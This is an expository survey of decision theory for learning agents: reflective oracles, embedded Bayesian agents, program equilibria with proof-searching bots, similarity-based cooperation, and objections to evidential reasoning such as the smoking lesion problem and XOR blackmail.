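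An agent that plans optimally over all computable strategies is itself not computable, so two such agents would be missing from each other's lists of strategies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solves this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold, even when that program can consult the oracle. A program could query whether it will itself output 1 more than half the time and then do the opposite, so either definite answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which puts it at the threshold, where the rules allow a random answer.

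With this device, the list can contain every computable strategy and the optimal strategies of agents that use the list. But in a general environment, even accurate predictions don't guarantee good play. An agent that wrongly believes an action would be catastrophic never tries it, so it never discovers the mistake. The 2016 paper therefore uses Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. If all agents do this, they come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in the long run.

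No real system has a reflective oracle. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) add in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the world contains other systems at least as complex as the agent, so no practical list of hypotheses would include an exact description of the world. A Bayesian agent without a grain of truth can become confident in false beliefs. Their alternative agent keeps a set of possible models, without assigning probabilities to all of them, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome. This agent found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, but their implementation handles only problems without states.

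### Agents that predict themselves

In Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, an agent has beliefs about the others but treats its own action as a free choice that gives no evidence about them. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which specifies everything, including the agent's own behavior. When the agent considers an action, it predicts its partner's choice from the universes that fit that action. The two players' simultaneous choices are linked only in the agent's beliefs, because no universe contains a causal link between them.

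In one example, two identical agents can come to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They care only about the current round, so they have no reason to fear retaliation. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each assigns a prior probability α to its partner being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the partner's policy is drawn independently from a list of possible policies. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting against a copy and 1 less against an independent partner, so an agent cooperates once it believes its partner is more likely than not to be a copy.

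Suppose α is 10%, and a policy drawn from the list has a 1/8 chance of defecting in all of the first three rounds and a 1/16 chance of defecting in all of the first four. Both agents defect at first. Each time their actions match, the copy hypothesis becomes more probable, because an independent partner might have acted differently. Its probability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/8), or 47%, after three rounds and 64% after four, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round on.

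The outcome depends on the prior. If α is only 1% and the list gives 5% to the policy that always defects, both agents defect forever, because a long run of defection never becomes surprising enough to make them stop. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because describing two copies takes about half as much information as describing two different agents of similar complexity. A prior based on simplicity therefore gives a pair of copies far more weight than any particular unrelated pair, although there are many more unrelated pairs.

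A subjective embedded equilibrium is one of two new kinds of equilibrium. In it, each agent best-responds to its own beliefs, including beliefs about what its action reveals, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Beliefs about actions that nobody takes remain untested. For example, two cooperating copies may each believe that if it defected, the other would too, and nothing they observe contradicts this.

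An embedded equilibrium is stricter, because all agents must judge untaken actions using the same account of how their policies are related. The result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium if they agree that their policies are unrelated, but mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium if they agree that their policies are copies. No correlated equilibrium allows this, because a player who disobeys the mediator still assumes that the others will follow their recommendations.

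The table sets out what the proofs cover. All the Bayesian agents have a grain of truth.

| Learners | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based learners with accurate estimates in the limit | The environment responds to the policy | If the policy converges, it is ratifiable |
| Bayesian agents with separate beliefs about themselves and others | Repeated game, all actions visible | Play approaches a Nash equilibrium |
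| Thompson samplers with a reflective oracle | Unknown environment with several agents | Play approaches a Nash equilibrium |
| Embedded Bayesian agents | Repeated game, all actions visible | Play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium |
| Embedded Bayesian agents with identical beliefs | Repeated game, all actions visible | Play approaches an embedded equilibrium |

The embedded agents in these theorems update their beliefs exactly and plan infinitely far ahead. Meulemans and colleagues prove that lists with a grain of truth exist for embedded agents too, but the agents are not computable and must all share one oracle. A trained network has neither exact beliefs nor such an oracle, and it is still unknown how much of the result holds under approximation.

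The subjective equilibrium also rules out little outside repeated games with known payoffs. If agents are unsure of the rewards, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs, because each agent may believe that any deviation leads to disaster. An agent that treats its action as evidence is especially prone to this belief, since it may take its own deviation as a sign that it lives in a bad universe.

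Cooperation does not prove that an agent reasons evidentially. In another example, an agent with separate beliefs comes to cooperate with its copy because it thinks its action causes the copy's action. That belief is false, but no round of mutual cooperation or mutual defection contradicts it.

### Programs that inspect each other

Players who can inspect each other may cooperate without treating their own choices as evidence of what the other will choose. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's code and picks an action. A program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies the idea to a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

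The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 3 each. A player who switches to any other program makes the opposing CliqueBot defect and earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. A causal reasoner would accept this argument, because the switch causes the other program to defect. However, CliqueBot also defects against a copy of itself that has one extra space in its code.

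Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyse programs that look for proofs. DupocBot searches all proofs up to a certain length, cooperates if one shows that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough, even though each has to prove that the other finds a proof. If there were a short enough proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The proof system can verify this conditional statement, and a version of Löb's theorem then yields the proof itself.

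Mutual defection is still a program equilibrium, so transparency makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their experiments, more information allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation and led the replicator dynamics to select more of it.

Similarity-based cooperation needs much less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each policy sees only a measure of how different the two policies are, and a typical policy cooperates if the difference is below a threshold. Suppose two such policies are measured as similar 95% of the time, and both see the same measurement. Each then averages 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9. A policy that always defects but is measured as similar with probability s earns 1 + 4s against one of them, so it gains nothing unless s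 is above 47.5%. The measure therefore has to detect the differences that matter for this game, which may exist even between policies with similar code.

These arrangements differ from the similarity equilibrium of Kundu and colleagues, where b stays the same whatever a player does. In that equilibrium, defectors go unpunished, and the only reason to cooperate is that a player's choice is evidence about the other players.

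### Objections to treating a choice as evidence

The standard objection to evidential reasoning is the smoking lesion problem. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Evidential reasoning seems to advise against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer. Similar agents raise the same worry. Two copies may have agreed on 95% of past questions only because the questions were easy, in which case their record is weak evidence that they would agree on a hard dilemma. Kundu and colleagues found that some language models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

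*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes two defences of evidential reasoning. According to the tickle defence, people notice their urge to smoke before they decide. The urge is already evidence about the lesion, so the decision adds none. The ratification defence only allows choices the agent would still endorse after learning it had made them. Someone who learned they were not going to smoke would conclude that they probably lacked the lesion, and would then prefer to smoke.

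Both defences can also undermine cooperation between copies. An agent that has noticed its own inclination to cooperate already has evidence about what its copy will do, so its final choice may add little further evidence. Cooperation fails the ratification test because an agent confident that it and its copy have decided to cooperate would earn 5 by defecting. Q-learners abandon cooperation for the same reason.

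Neither defence helps in a harder case called XOR blackmail. A perfect predictor sends the agent a letter saying that either the agent will pay the predictor $100 or it has a harmful lesion, but not both. The predictor sends the letter only when this is true. Evidential reasoning recommends paying, because paying is evidence that the agent doesn't have the lesion. Suppose 1% of agents have the lesion, whether or not they would pay. Agents that would pay get the letter whenever they don't have the lesion, so they lose $99 on average. Agents that would refuse get the letter only if they have the lesion, and they pay the predictor nothing.

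Causal reasoning can also fail. In one of Casper's examples, a predictor puts −$1 in the box it expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other. An agent that thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $3 expects to gain $1 from either, so it agrees to play. It loses $1 every time, and a causal reasoner can keep playing because it never treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction.

A third proposal, functional decision theory, tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. It recommends cooperating with copies and refusing the blackmailer. But the agent must work out what would follow if a deterministic program produced an output other than its actual one, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that nobody has yet given this a precise mathematical definition. They defend evidential reasoning for embedded agents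 because, in their view, causal reasoning is right for an agent outside the system it models but discards useful information when the agent is part of that system.

The dispute is about what a single copy should do. A developer who trains the model, however, selects a policy that causes the behaviour of every copy. If the copies will meet only each other, always cooperating gives each 3 and always defecting gives each 1, so the developer should choose cooperation under both theories. If a share f of the partners are impostors that always defect, the cooperative policy averages 3(1 − f), which is better than always defecting if f is below two thirds. A policy that could recognise the impostors would score higher than either of these.
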